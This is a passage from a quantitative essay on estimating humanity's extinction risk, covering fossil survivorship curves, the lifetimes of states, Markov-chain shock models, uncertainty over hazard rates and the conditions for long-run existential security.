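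Most tests on mammals have used genera or families. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, repeated the test on individual species and found nearly straight lines for all six of the largest mammal orders. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) were an exception, because older species seemed more likely to die out. But she had few hominin species, and the pattern weakens with a more conservative species list. The pattern may only reflect that researchers are too eager to name new human species.

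The foraminifera, whose extinction rate roughly doubles between the ages of one million and forty million years, are the best-known case of mild ageing. They fit a Weibull distribution, in which the cumulative hazard grows as a power k of age:

H(t) = (t/s)^k and h(t) = kH(t)/t

The constant s sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is above 1. For the foraminifera, k is about 1.2.

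Even this case is disputed. According to *Survivorship analysis of fossil taxa when real-time extinction rates vary*, the apparent ageing probably comes from the way taxonomists divide a continuously evolving lineage into species. The same paper shows that changes in the extinction rate over geological time can straighten a survivorship curve and hide real ageing. Doran, Arnold and colleagues (2006), in *Is Extinction Age Dependent?*, trace the apparent ageing to short-lived species that appear after extinction events. The shape of a survivorship curve, whether straight or curved, is therefore weak evidence of whether the extinction rate is constant or changes with age.

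For natural risks to humanity, the dispute makes little difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite survivorship curves like Van Valen's to justify their constant rate. If humanity's extinction rate instead rose with age as the foraminifera's seems to, the present rate would be 1.2 times the average over our history. The 10-to-1 bound from 200,000 years of survival would loosen from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 72,000, and the rate would take another six million years to double.

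Among marine animals the trend runs the other way, and older genera are more likely to survive an extinction event. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether genera really become tougher with age. They gave each simulated genus a fixed toughness and a random dose of luck at each event, then removed as many genera as the fossil record shows dying out. This model accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in survival probabilities, and letting toughness change with age hardly improved the fit. The fragile genera die first, so the survivors are a tougher group even if none of them has changed. (Uncertainty about the rate facing a single species produces a similar apparent decline.)

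Constant rates also seem to be limited to stable periods. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on extinction risk in the stable periods before and after a mass extinction, but a strong effect during it, when older lineages died out faster. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* found that age made no difference over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but that older species were at greater risk during the decline in its last ten million years.

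Other species are a roughly fair comparison for humanity's natural risk but a poor one for its risk this century, because none of them faced dangers of its own making and the fossil record is too coarse to show brief rises in risk. Suppose a species' extinction rate is normally one in a million a year and rises a thousandfold for 200 years. That adds 0.2 to its cumulative hazard, as much as 200,000 ordinary years would, but a palaeontologist who pooled data from hundreds of species would hardly notice the rise.

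### Ageing in states

The lifetimes of states are closer to the timescale of most forecasts. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fit an exponential distribution, so an old empire is as likely to collapse in a given year as a young one. The mean lifetime was about 220 years, which implies a constant rate of 0.45 percent a year. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reached the same conclusion from 168 empires with a mean lifetime of 298 years.

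In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of termination among hundreds of premodern states rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. If they are right, a constant rate fitted to all states overstates the danger to a new state and understates it for one more than 200 years old. By contrast, a person's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a press release on the study.

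The disagreement is partly about which states to count. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, while a hazard rate that rises with age makes the standard deviation smaller than the mean. In Ciliberti's data the two are close, with a standard deviation of 310 years and a mean of 298. But two of his empires, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty, lasted about 2,000 years each, and without them the standard deviation falls to roughly 250 years and the mean to 277. Removing the longest-lived states from any sample has some effect of this kind, so this doesn't establish that the hazard rate rises with age, but it shows how much the result depends on a few cases.

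The dates of those cases are uncertain. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, which reprints Arbesman's data, gives Elam only 1,000 years. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) describes the database from which Scheffer and colleagues drew 324 states. Kemp excluded Elam, Venice and 28 other polities because their dates or statehood were too doubtful. Such exclusions probably can't explain the whole difference. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, with 291 polities. But the two databases are not independent, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources.

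The evidence for ageing in states is therefore suggestive, and neither side finds that the rate keeps rising after 200 years. Its implications for humanity are less clear. Kemp's "terminations" include the complete collapse of a society, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. Nearly all of these events left people alive to found the next state.

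Unlike humanity as a whole, states also have rivals that can annex them. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model of the Old World in which internal collapse accounts for only 30 percent of endings, and annexation by a growing rival accounts for the rest. States are therefore better evidence about the disasters that might weaken civilisation than about the rate of existential catastrophe.

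### Shocks that arrive before recovery

A society's condition may be a good predictor of its risk even if its age is not. Ciliberti finds no effect of age on an empire's risk, yet the empires in his data that outlasted the average shrank over the last fifth of their lives. The Poisson model leaves out such warning signs because it treats every disaster as if it struck an equally healthy population.

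The simplest fix is to use a model with several states, known as a Markov chain. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a forum post by a writer with an actuarial background, introduces the method with a standard medical example in which a patient can be healthy, sick or dead. Patients move between healthy and sick at given rates, and death is permanent. The equivalent states for humanity are normal, weakened and extinct.

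Take an illustrative world in which shocks strike at an average rate of 1 percent a year. A shock to a normal population kills everyone with probability 2 percent and otherwise leaves the population weakened. A shock to a weakened population kills everyone with probability 20 percent. Weakened populations recover at rate r, so the average recovery takes 1/r years. If n is the probability that humanity is alive and normal, and w the probability that it is alive and weakened, then

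n′ = −0.01n + rw

w′ = 0.0098n − (0.002 + r)w

The survival probability is S = n + w, and the hazard rate is (0.0002n + 0.002w)/(n + w). Starting from a normal population, the same shock rate gives very different results:

| Average recovery time | Hazard rate in the long run | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.020% a year | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 year | 0.022% a year | 97.8% | 80.5% |
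| 20 years | 0.049% a year | 95.7% | 61.7% |
| 100 years | 0.105% a year | 93.4% | 36.5% |

The first row is the Poisson model. In the other rows, the hazard rate starts at 0.02 percent, rises as it becomes more likely that humanity is still recovering from an earlier shock, and then levels off. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* reaches the same qualitative result, an exponential curve with a "slightly higher" hazard, but the increase is slight only if recovery is quick compared with the time between shocks. With a recovery time of a century, the rate ends up five times as high.

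Clustering makes this worse, mainly because later shocks hit a weakened population. Suppose the shocks come in pairs, one pair every 200 years on average, with the second shock always arriving before the population has recovered from the first. The average shock rate is still 1 percent a year. If the first shock has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and the second has a 20 percent chance, each pair kills everyone with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or 21.6 percent. The extinction rate is then 0.108 percent a year, even if the population recovers completely between pairs. If the second shock were no more lethal than the first, each pair would kill everyone with probability 3.96 percent, and the extinction rate would be very slightly below the Poisson figure.

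The evidence on whether real shocks leave people weaker is mixed. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* finds that population downturns made the survivors more resilient. Its authors speculate that crises helped people learn about their land and strengthened networks for sharing knowledge, but they add that farming land more intensively may raise the risk of a worse collapse later. *Resilience* describes the Pueblo societies of the south-western United States, which went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. To represent a population that learns from disasters, the model needs a "hardened" state with a lower death rate than the normal one. The Poisson model would overstate the risk to such a population.

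The rates in a Markov chain also depend only on the present state, not on how long it has lasted. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* describes this as a known flaw in medical models, since patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die. Its author expects such effects to be minor for existential risk. That seems too optimistic for recovery from a disaster, since the second year after a nuclear war would be very different from the fiftieth. Splitting the weakened state into several stages would capture the difference, but each stage needs its own rates, and there are hardly any data to estimate them.

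### Dangers that get only one trial

Talbot Page, an economist who wrote about environmental risk, pointed out that some dangers do not involve repeated draws. The hypothesis that something is catastrophic is either true or false, and the first real test shows which.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Imagine that they had put the chance at one in a thousand. Governments have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and if each had carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, humanity would have had only a 14 percent chance of surviving them all. In fact the risk concerned a fixed physical question. If the first explosion could not ignite the air, a second one like it could not either, and the chance of surviving the whole series was 99.9 percent. (Hydrogen bombs create different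 conditions, so the first of those was partly a new trial.)

Treating a single trial as a recurring risk exaggerates the long-run danger, and the exaggeration grows with each repetition the model assumes. The correct model is a one-time drop in the survival curve, as with a transition risk.

Many cases lie somewhere in between, because a danger can be real without striking every time. Let q be the probability that it is real and d the probability that one exposure would then kill everyone. The chance of surviving n exposures is

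1 − q + q(1 − d)^n

Page's case is d = 1, where a real danger is certain to strike at the first exposure. Surviving one exposure therefore rules the danger out, and the chance of surviving any number of exposures is 1 − q. When d is less than 1, survival leaves some chance that the danger is real. If q and d are both 10 percent, for example, surviving one exposure lowers that chance only from 10 to 9.1 percent.

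The opposite mistake is to treat a recurring danger as a test that humanity has passed. The peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that such a crisis need not end in war, but nuclear arsenals remained. Advanced AI, often given as an example of a transition risk, may not be a single trial either, since each more capable system could pose a danger that the earlier ones did not.

### When the forecast changes the risk

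People may react to an estimate of existential risk and so change the rate it was supposed to describe. This doesn't happen with radioactive decay, because atoms decay at the same rate whatever physicists publish about them.

To see how, imagine a danger with a rate of 1 percent a year if nobody worries about it. The more alarming the published forecast, the more governments do, and they reduce the rate by half of whatever the forecast says. With both quantities in percent a year,

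actual rate = 1 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 1 percent leads to an actual rate of 0.5 percent, and a forecast of 0.5 percent leads to 0.75 percent. Only a forecast of 0.67 percent comes true. Someone who later checks the 1 percent forecast against events may conclude that the forecasters were alarmist, even though their warning halved the risk.

Fear can also increase the danger. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. If the actual rate, in percent, is 0.5 plus half the forecast, a forecast of 0.5 percent produces a rate of 0.75 percent. If forecasters keep revising their figure to match, they end up at 1 percent, twice the rate that a forecast of zero would produce.

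People's reactions to the past also distort estimates based on it. In the year after the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. To the extent that such measures worked, estimates based on the crises before 1963 overstate the rate afterwards. A long quiet period can also lead people to think the precautions are unnecessary, and estimates based on the quiet years then understate the current danger.

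Forecasters can fix this by stating the behaviour that a rate assumes. They can give one rate if governments carry on as they are and another if governments respond as expected. The two rates may differ by a lot without contradicting each other.

### When a varying rate is good enough

A Poisson model whose rate changes over time works well if the changes follow a timetable that does not depend on the disasters. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, apply this approach to increasingly severe events such as floods. They set each year's hazard rate equal to that year's probability of an event too large for the defences.

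A flood wall with a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the annual chance of failure instead rises steadily from 1 to 2 percent over that time, the wall's chance of lasting drops to 47 percent, so an engineer who ignored the trend would think the wall safer than it is. Read and Vogel also warn that lowering the threshold for what counts as an event gives more data but makes the events less independent.

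The same approach suits asteroid impacts and other natural dangers that people can do little to change, if recovery is quick compared with the time between shocks. It can also cover technological or political change if someone can forecast how the hazard rate will change.

Even for the example above with a recovery time of 100 years, a Poisson model with a rate that climbs from 0.02 to 0.105 percent a year would give every survival probability correctly, as calculated from the start. But in a Poisson process, learning that humanity has survived a shock gives no reason to revise the future rate, whereas in the state model the hazard rate just after such a shock is 0.2 percent a year, ten times the rate for a normal population. A varying-rate Poisson model is therefore a good approximation as long as nothing we might learn before the catastrophe, such as a disaster survived, a test passed or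 a change of policy, would change the forecast much.

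## What changes when the rate itself is uncertain?

Nobody knows the hazard rate for existential catastrophe, and the record since 1945 provides little evidence for choosing between rates that differ a hundredfold. When several rates are plausible, the correct method is to calculate the survival probability under each one and then average those probabilities. Averaging the rates first and treating the result as known can greatly understate the chance of survival over long periods.

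Suppose the rate is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.0001 per century. The low rate is one in a million per year, about half the highest median rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals. The average of the two rates is 0.05005 per century, which gives an e^(−5.005), or 0.7 percent, chance of surviving 100 centuries. But the chance of survival is e^(−10), or practically zero, at the high rate and e^(−0.01), or 99 percent, at the low rate. The average of these two probabilities is 49.5 percent.

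The 0.7 percent figure would be right if the rate were known to be about 0.05, but nobody in this example thinks it is.

| Centuries survived | Survival, using the average rate | Survival, averaging the probabilities | Chance that the rate is the high one, given survival | Effective hazard rate per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.050 |
| 1 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 47.5% | 0.048 |
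| 10 | 60.6% | 68.3% | 26.9% | 0.027 |
| 50 | 8.2% | 50.1% | 0.7% | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

The effective hazard rate in the last column is the hazard rate of the averaged survival curve. At each date it equals the average of the two rates, weighted by how probable each one is given that humanity has survived to that date.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. The graph of e^(−λt) against λ bends upwards, so the average of its values at several rates is higher than its value at the average rate. Writing E for the average over the possible rates,

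E[e^(−λt)] ≥ e^(−E[λ]t)

The two sides are equal only if t is zero or the rate is known exactly. The same inequality holds with the cumulative hazard H(t) in place of λt, so it also covers rates that change over time. At first the gap is about half the variance of the rate times t², so the two methods nearly agree for the first century.

### A continuous range of rates

Most people's uncertainty covers more than two rates. A gamma distribution spreads the probability over all positive rates, with density

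f(λ) = b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

Here a sets the shape of the distribution, b is a length of time, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is a/b. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

S(t) = (b^a / Γ(a)) ∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)λ) dλ

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. It has the same form as the one that defines the constant for a gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so it equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a. The survival probability is therefore

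S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

and dividing −S′(t) by S(t) gives the effective hazard rate:

h(t) = a/(b + t)

This rate starts at the mean, a/b, and falls towards zero, although every possible rate is constant. After t years of survival, the distribution over rates is still gamma, with the same a and b + t in place of b. In effect, b is the number of years of survival that the forecaster has already taken into account. Someone who began with a = 1 and b = 419 years in 1945 would have b = 500 in 2026, and shouldn't count the 81 years since 1945 as evidence again.

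If the hazard rate has a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 500 years, the chance of surviving the next century is 500/600, or 5/6, which matches Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk. Other gamma distributions also match his estimate but imply very different chances of surviving to later dates.

| Uncertainty about the rate | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 1,000 | Survival to year 10,000 |
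|---|---|---|---|
| None (known constant rate) | 83.3% | 16.2% | 1 in 83 million |
| a = 4, b = 2,144 years | 83.3% | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| a = 1, b = 500 years | 83.3% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| a = 0.25, b = 93 years | 83.3% | 54.0% | 31% |

When a is 1, humanity has an even chance of lasting another b + t years. That is 500 years now, and 1,000 years after the first 500 have passed. This resembles Lindy's law, the observation that the older a technology is, the longer it is expected to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that lifetimes follow a power law if expected remaining life is proportional to age. The gamma formula approaches a power law at long times.

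### From mortality to discount rates

Demographers developed this mathematics to study populations in which some people are frailer than others. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, constructed life tables for such populations and derived the gamma formula. As with the fossil genera, the frailest tend to die first, so the group's death rate can fall even if each person's risk never changes. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, describe this fall as spurious age dependence and trace related ideas to studies of labour turnover in the 1950s and earlier. For existential risk there is only one civilisation, so the probability that a given rate is the true one replaces the share of people with a given frailty.

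In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) applied the same reasoning to discount rates, which measure how quickly the present value of a benefit shrinks the further away it is. At a constant discount rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, the same formula as for survival at a constant hazard rate. Weitzman argued that if r is uncertain, one should average these discount factors, not the rates. At a high rate, a distant dollar is worth almost nothing today, so high rates influence the average less as t grows, and the effective discount rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) note in *Declining Discount Rates* that the British and French governments have adopted discount rates that decline over time.

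*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) connects how people discount delayed rewards to uncertainty about the hazard rate. If a promised reward might be lost at a known constant hazard rate, a risk-neutral person should discount it exponentially. Yet people in experiments behave as if the hazard rate fell with the length of the delay, and an unknown constant rate produces the same pattern.

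Weitzman's argument was controversial in economics because it depends on which quantity one averages. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if one averages a project's value at a future date instead of its value today, the effective discount rate rises towards its maximum. There is no such choice with survival probabilities, because the rules of probability require averaging the chance of survival under each possible hazard rate, weighted by how likely that rate is.

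### What the decline means

The effective hazard rate falls because survival is evidence that the true rate was low, not because anything has made the world safer. In the two-rate example, if the true rate is 0.1 per century, it is still 0.1 in the hundredth century. But almost all the histories that last that long had a rate of 0.0001 from the start.

The effective rate for a distant century is therefore the probability of catastrophe in that century, given what we know today and assuming humanity survives until then. It doesn't depend on the dispute about survivorship, which concerns what people can learn from their own survival, because a forecast made today only has to count the possible histories that reach each date.

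A new weapon could raise the true rate at any time, and the past decline in the effective rate would offer no protection. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the decline will continue whatever people do.

### When the possible rates are rising

The decline can disappear or reverse if the possible rates themselves rise with time. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the exact condition:

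slope of the effective hazard rate = average slope of the possible hazard curves − variance of the possible hazard rates

The effective rate changes at a speed equal to the average slope of the possible hazard curves minus the variance of their rates, where both use the probabilities that apply after survival to the date in question. If each possible rate is constant, the average slope is zero and the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance, which is also Weitzman's result for discount rates. If the possible curves rise, the effective rate rises whenever their average slope is greater than the variance.

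Suppose the hazard rate grows by 1 percent a year from an unknown starting level, which has a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.2 percent a year and shape parameter a = 1. The effective rate is then 0.40 percent a year after 100 years and 0.65 percent after 200, and it eventually approaches 1 percent. Survival is still evidence for a low starting level, but the growth in the hazard rate outweighs that effect.

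If the possible curves grow more slowly, however, the effective rate can eventually fall even though every curve keeps rising. If the curves are straight lines that start at zero, with gamma-distributed slopes (a = 1) and an average slope that takes the rate to 0.2 percent a year after a century, the effective rate rises for about 316 years, peaks at 0.32 percent a year, and then falls.

A forecaster might also be unsure whether the rate is rising. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) studies a mixture of a constant hazard and a rising one, and finds that the effective rate falls at first and rises later. The forecaster could therefore see the effective rate fall for a long time and still be right to expect it to rise.

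### A falling rate or an unknown constant one?

People who have survived for a long time cannot tell from survival alone whether the danger declined or was low all along.

A falling hazard rate and a constant but unknown one can produce survival curves that are identical at every date. Suppose the hazard rate in one world starts at 0.2 percent a year and falls, halving every century. In another world, the rate is constant, with a 74.9 percent chance that it is zero, a 21.6 percent chance that it is 0.69 percent a year, a 3.1 percent chance that it is 1.39 percent, and a small remaining chance that it is a higher multiple of 0.69 percent. Both worlds have an 86.6 percent chance of surviving the first century and a 74.9 percent chance of surviving forever.

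This works because the chances in the second world follow a Poisson distribution. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) uses the same construction for the fall in human death rates after birth. Each person carries a random number of "clocks", each able to kill at a constant rate, and people with more clocks tend to die sooner. The paper shows that constant-rate clocks can reproduce a falling hazard curve if and only if it is a mixture of exponentially declining curves. Many of the smooth declines a forecaster might propose meet this condition.

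Humanity's history shows only that the catastrophe has not happened yet. Under any theory, the probability of that observation is S(t), the probability of surviving to time t, so two theories with the same survival curve fit it equally well, however long we wait.

Demographers face the problem even with many completed lifetimes to study. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) finds that death rates look constant after age 110. Each person's risk may stop rising at that age, or it may keep rising exponentially while the deaths of the frailest people keep the group's death rate from rising. Vaupel and Missov show that either explanation can produce a level death rate.

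*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the analogous point for how AI agents' success rates vary with task length. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the explanations. Doing the same for existential risk would require several civilisations that faced the same unknown rate.

We can look for evidence other than survival, such as whether governments have reduced their arsenals or whether a defence has worked against smaller disasters. This matters because the case for keeping precautions depends on which explanation is right. If precautions caused the rate to fall, abandoning them could raise it again, but if the rate was always low, they may have made little difference.

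### Do very low rates dominate the answer?

One objection to averaging over rates is that a small credence in very low rates determines the long-run answer. Suppose someone puts 99 percent on a rate of 0.1 per century and 1 percent on 0.0001. If humanity survives 100 centuries, the probability that the low rate is the true one rises to 99.5 percent. The expected length of the future, which is the average of 1/λ, is about 110 centuries, and the low rate contributes 100 of them.

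Even smaller credences can have a larger effect. A one-in-a-million credence in a rate of one in a billion per century would add 1,000 centuries to the expected length. With a gamma distribution over the rate, the expected length is infinite whenever the shape parameter a is 1 or less. Weitzman found a similar problem with discount rates in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, where even an infinitesimal probability of rates near zero can make the expected present cost of climate damage approach infinity.

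But the low rate's dominance doesn't make survival likely. In the 99-to-1 example, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is just under 1 percent, because a low rate can never contribute more to the chance of survival than the credence one gives it. Humanity would also have to survive 46 centuries before the low rate became more likely than the high one.

Ignoring the low rates is not cautious either, because it requires a strong claim about the far future. Anyone who forecasts a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries must put the probability of a constant rate as low as 0.0001 at about 0.7 percent or less. Someone who uses a single average rate makes that claim without arguing for it.

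A more serious reply is that the example assumes the true rate stays the same for 10,000 years. If each century instead had an equal chance of either rate, independently of the others, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 0.76 percent, almost the same as with the average rate. The working paper *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes the corresponding point that uncertainty lowers the long-run discount rate when the uncertainty is persistent, meaning that a rate which is low now will probably still be low much later. Weitzman accepts that if rates eventually return to a known average, his result can hold for centuries and still fail over millennia.

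The relevant credence is therefore that the rate stays very low for the whole period, and this may be much smaller than the credence that the rate is low today. Any particular figure for it is also hard to justify. In the table of gamma distributions, the three uncertain forecasts give the same risk for the next century, but their chances of survival to year 10,000 range from 0.1 to 31 percent. Most of that difference comes from how much probability each forecast puts on rates near zero, and another century of survival would do little to show which is right.

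The objection is therefore strongest against estimates of the expected length of the future, which can change a thousandfold depending on a credence too small for anyone to assess. The chance of surviving to a given date is less sensitive, because changing a credence by one percentage point changes that chance by at most one percentage point.

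## Why does a low rate today not establish security?

In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that if this death rate never changed, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

The death rate doubles about every eight years of adult life, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (other estimates say six or seven). *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits a line to the death rates of American men in 2010–2019, which gives a rate of about 0.17 percent a year at age 40 and 5.2 percent at age 80. If the rate stayed at 0.07 percent a year, a 20-year-old would have a 96 percent chance of reaching 80. If it follows the fitted line from age 40, the chance is about 55 percent.

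Nobody could learn from their own first twenty years that the risk of death rises later in life. Actuaries know it from millions of completed lives, and Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect* that once we have seen a life table, one more person's survival to a given age tells us very little. We have no life table for civilisations, so even if we knew today's hazard rate exactly, we could not tell from it whether the rate was about to rise.

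### Two hazard curves

Suppose the hazard rate on curve A is 0.01 percent a year today and grows continuously at 3 percent a year, while the rate on curve B is 0.2 percent and shrinks at the same pace. Today, A is twenty times safer. The cumulative hazards over 150 years are

H_A = ∫₀¹⁵⁰ 0.0001 e^(0.03t) dt = (0.0001/0.03)(e^4.5 − 1) = 0.297

H_B = ∫₀¹⁵⁰ 0.002 e^(−0.03t) dt = (0.002/0.03)(1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.066

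Converting these areas with 1 − e^(−H) gives a total risk of about 26 percent for A and 6 percent for B.

| Year | Rate on A | Rate on B | Total risk so far on A | Total risk so far on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% a year | 0.200% a year | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.013% a year | 0.148% a year | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.045% a year | 0.045% a year | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.201% a year | 0.010% a year | 6.2% | 6.1% |
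| 150 | 0.900% a year | 0.002% a year | 25.7% | 6.4% |

The rates cross after 50 years, but the total risks don't become equal until about year 100, because A accumulates less risk than B in the first 50 years. By year 200 the total risk on A is 74 percent, while the total on B never rises above 6.5 percent. Someone who assumed that both rates would stay at today's level would expect a risk of 1.5 percent on A and 26 percent on B over the 150 years, and would wrongly conclude that A is safer.

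Experience would not correct the mistake in time. On curve A, humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving the first fifty years, so we should expect a long calm period before the danger becomes serious.

In some published models, the hazard rate starts low and then rises. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing human extinction, so the present rate from this source is zero. Once the capability arrives, the rate rises to 0.00016 percent a year based on forecasts by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), or 0.023 percent based on forecasts by experts in the field. A century at the higher rate carries a risk of about 2.3 percent. Today's rate of zero is correct within the model, but this later risk cannot be inferred from it.

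### When is survival for ever possible?

A low hazard rate can add up to a high risk over time, even if the rate never rises. Bostrom describes a patient with severe heart disease whose risk of dying on any given day is small but accumulates. If that risk stayed at 0.5% a day, for example, the patient would have about an even chance of dying within five months.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) shows that a file on a hard drive, a species or a civilisation has zero chance of lasting for ever under a constant yearly risk, however low. For that chance to be above zero, the risk must fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total area under the hazard curve finite.

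Two simple curves show where the boundary lies. Measure time in centuries, starting at t = 1, and let both rates begin at c:

- If h(t) = c/t, then H(t) = c ln t and S(t) = t^(−c), which tends to zero.
- If h(t) = c/t², then H(t) = c(1 − 1/t), which never exceeds c, and S(t) levels off at e^(−c).

With c = 0.1 per century, the survival probabilities are as follows.

| Time t, in centuries | Survival if h = 0.1/t | Survival if h = 0.1/t² |
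|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 63.1% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.1% | 90.5% |
| For ever | 0% | 90.5% |

At t = 1,000, the rate on the first curve has fallen to 0.0001 per century, a thousandth of its starting value. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, because each tenfold increase in t removes about a fifth of the remaining survival probability.

A hazard rate that falls as c/t can't provide security on its own. This is the hazard rate of a Pareto distribution, which *the lindy effect* (2012) applies to the lifetimes of technologies. The effective hazard rate also falls this way at long times when a forecaster has a gamma distribution over an unknown constant rate. It keeps falling for as long as humanity survives, but the chance of surviving for ever is zero because a gamma distribution gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero.

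Even if catastrophe is certain eventually, the expected lifetime can be infinite. On the c/t curve, as with the gamma distribution, this happens whenever c is 1 or less. The finite-area condition is therefore the right test for permanent survival but a poor measure of expected lifetime.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the choice of curve depends on a single exponent, k. Dangerous technology multiplies the hazard rate by (1 + t)^k, while safety measures divide it by (1 + t)², so the rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the area under the curve is 2 and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If k is 1.5, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. In both cases the rate starts at 1 and always falls, so we cannot tell them apart from today's rate and its direction.

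Eubanks shows that a small constant risk can cancel the benefit of a falling one. Suppose someone stores a file on one drive, adds another drive in an independent location every year, and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in a given year, the file has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, because the chance that all the drives fail at once falls quickly as drives are added. But if there is also a fixed yearly chance, however tiny, that a giant comet destroys every drive, the file's chance of lasting forever falls to zero.

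### Existential security

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. This requires the total risk over humanity's whole future to be low, which is a stronger requirement than a finite area under the hazard curve. An area of 3 is finite, but it leaves only a 5 percent chance of survival.

Ord compares two futures that both begin with a risk of 1 percent per century. If the risk stays at 1 percent, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

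(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5 percent

Eubanks measures such cases by the number of periods at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. For Ord's falling risk, that is about ten centuries.

The speed of the decline matters a great deal. The table adds two further schedules to Ord's, all starting at 1 percent.

| Change in risk each century | Survival for 10 centuries | Survival for 100 centuries | Survival for ever |
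|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Falls by a hundredth | 90.8% | 52.9% | 36.7% |
| Falls by a tenth | 93.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Falls by half | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Suppose existential risk is 1 percent per century. Over the first thousand years, humanity's chance of survival is almost the same whether that risk stays constant or falls by a hundredth of its value each century. Over the whole future, humanity has a better than one in three chance of surviving if the risk keeps falling at that rate, but no chance if it stays constant. A government that had cut the risk to 1 percent per century therefore could not claim to have achieved security, even if it held the risk there for a thousand years.

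Ord thinks of the total risk as a budget that humanity has to spread over all future generations and cannot replenish. On this view, the risk never has to reach zero, but humanity has to both escape the immediate danger and build safeguards that last. The arithmetic does not show whether anything would make the risk fall on such a schedule.

The schedule also has to cover natural dangers. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his best guess for natural extinction risk is about one in 10,000 per century. The risk in his falling example drops below that level in the forty-fifth century. To stay on schedule after that, humanity would have to reduce natural risk too, for example by deflecting asteroids. If it removed every danger of its own making but left natural risk unchanged, it could expect to last about a million years, roughly as long as a typical species. Trammell and Aschenbrenner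 count only man-made catastrophes, so by "survival" they mean only that humanity doesn't destroy itself.

If the future has an end, the risk does not strictly have to keep falling. Suppose humanity could last at most a trillion years, until the last stars die. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would then add up to only about 1 percent. The same total allows an annual risk of one in 100 billion over a billion years, or one in 100 million over a million years.

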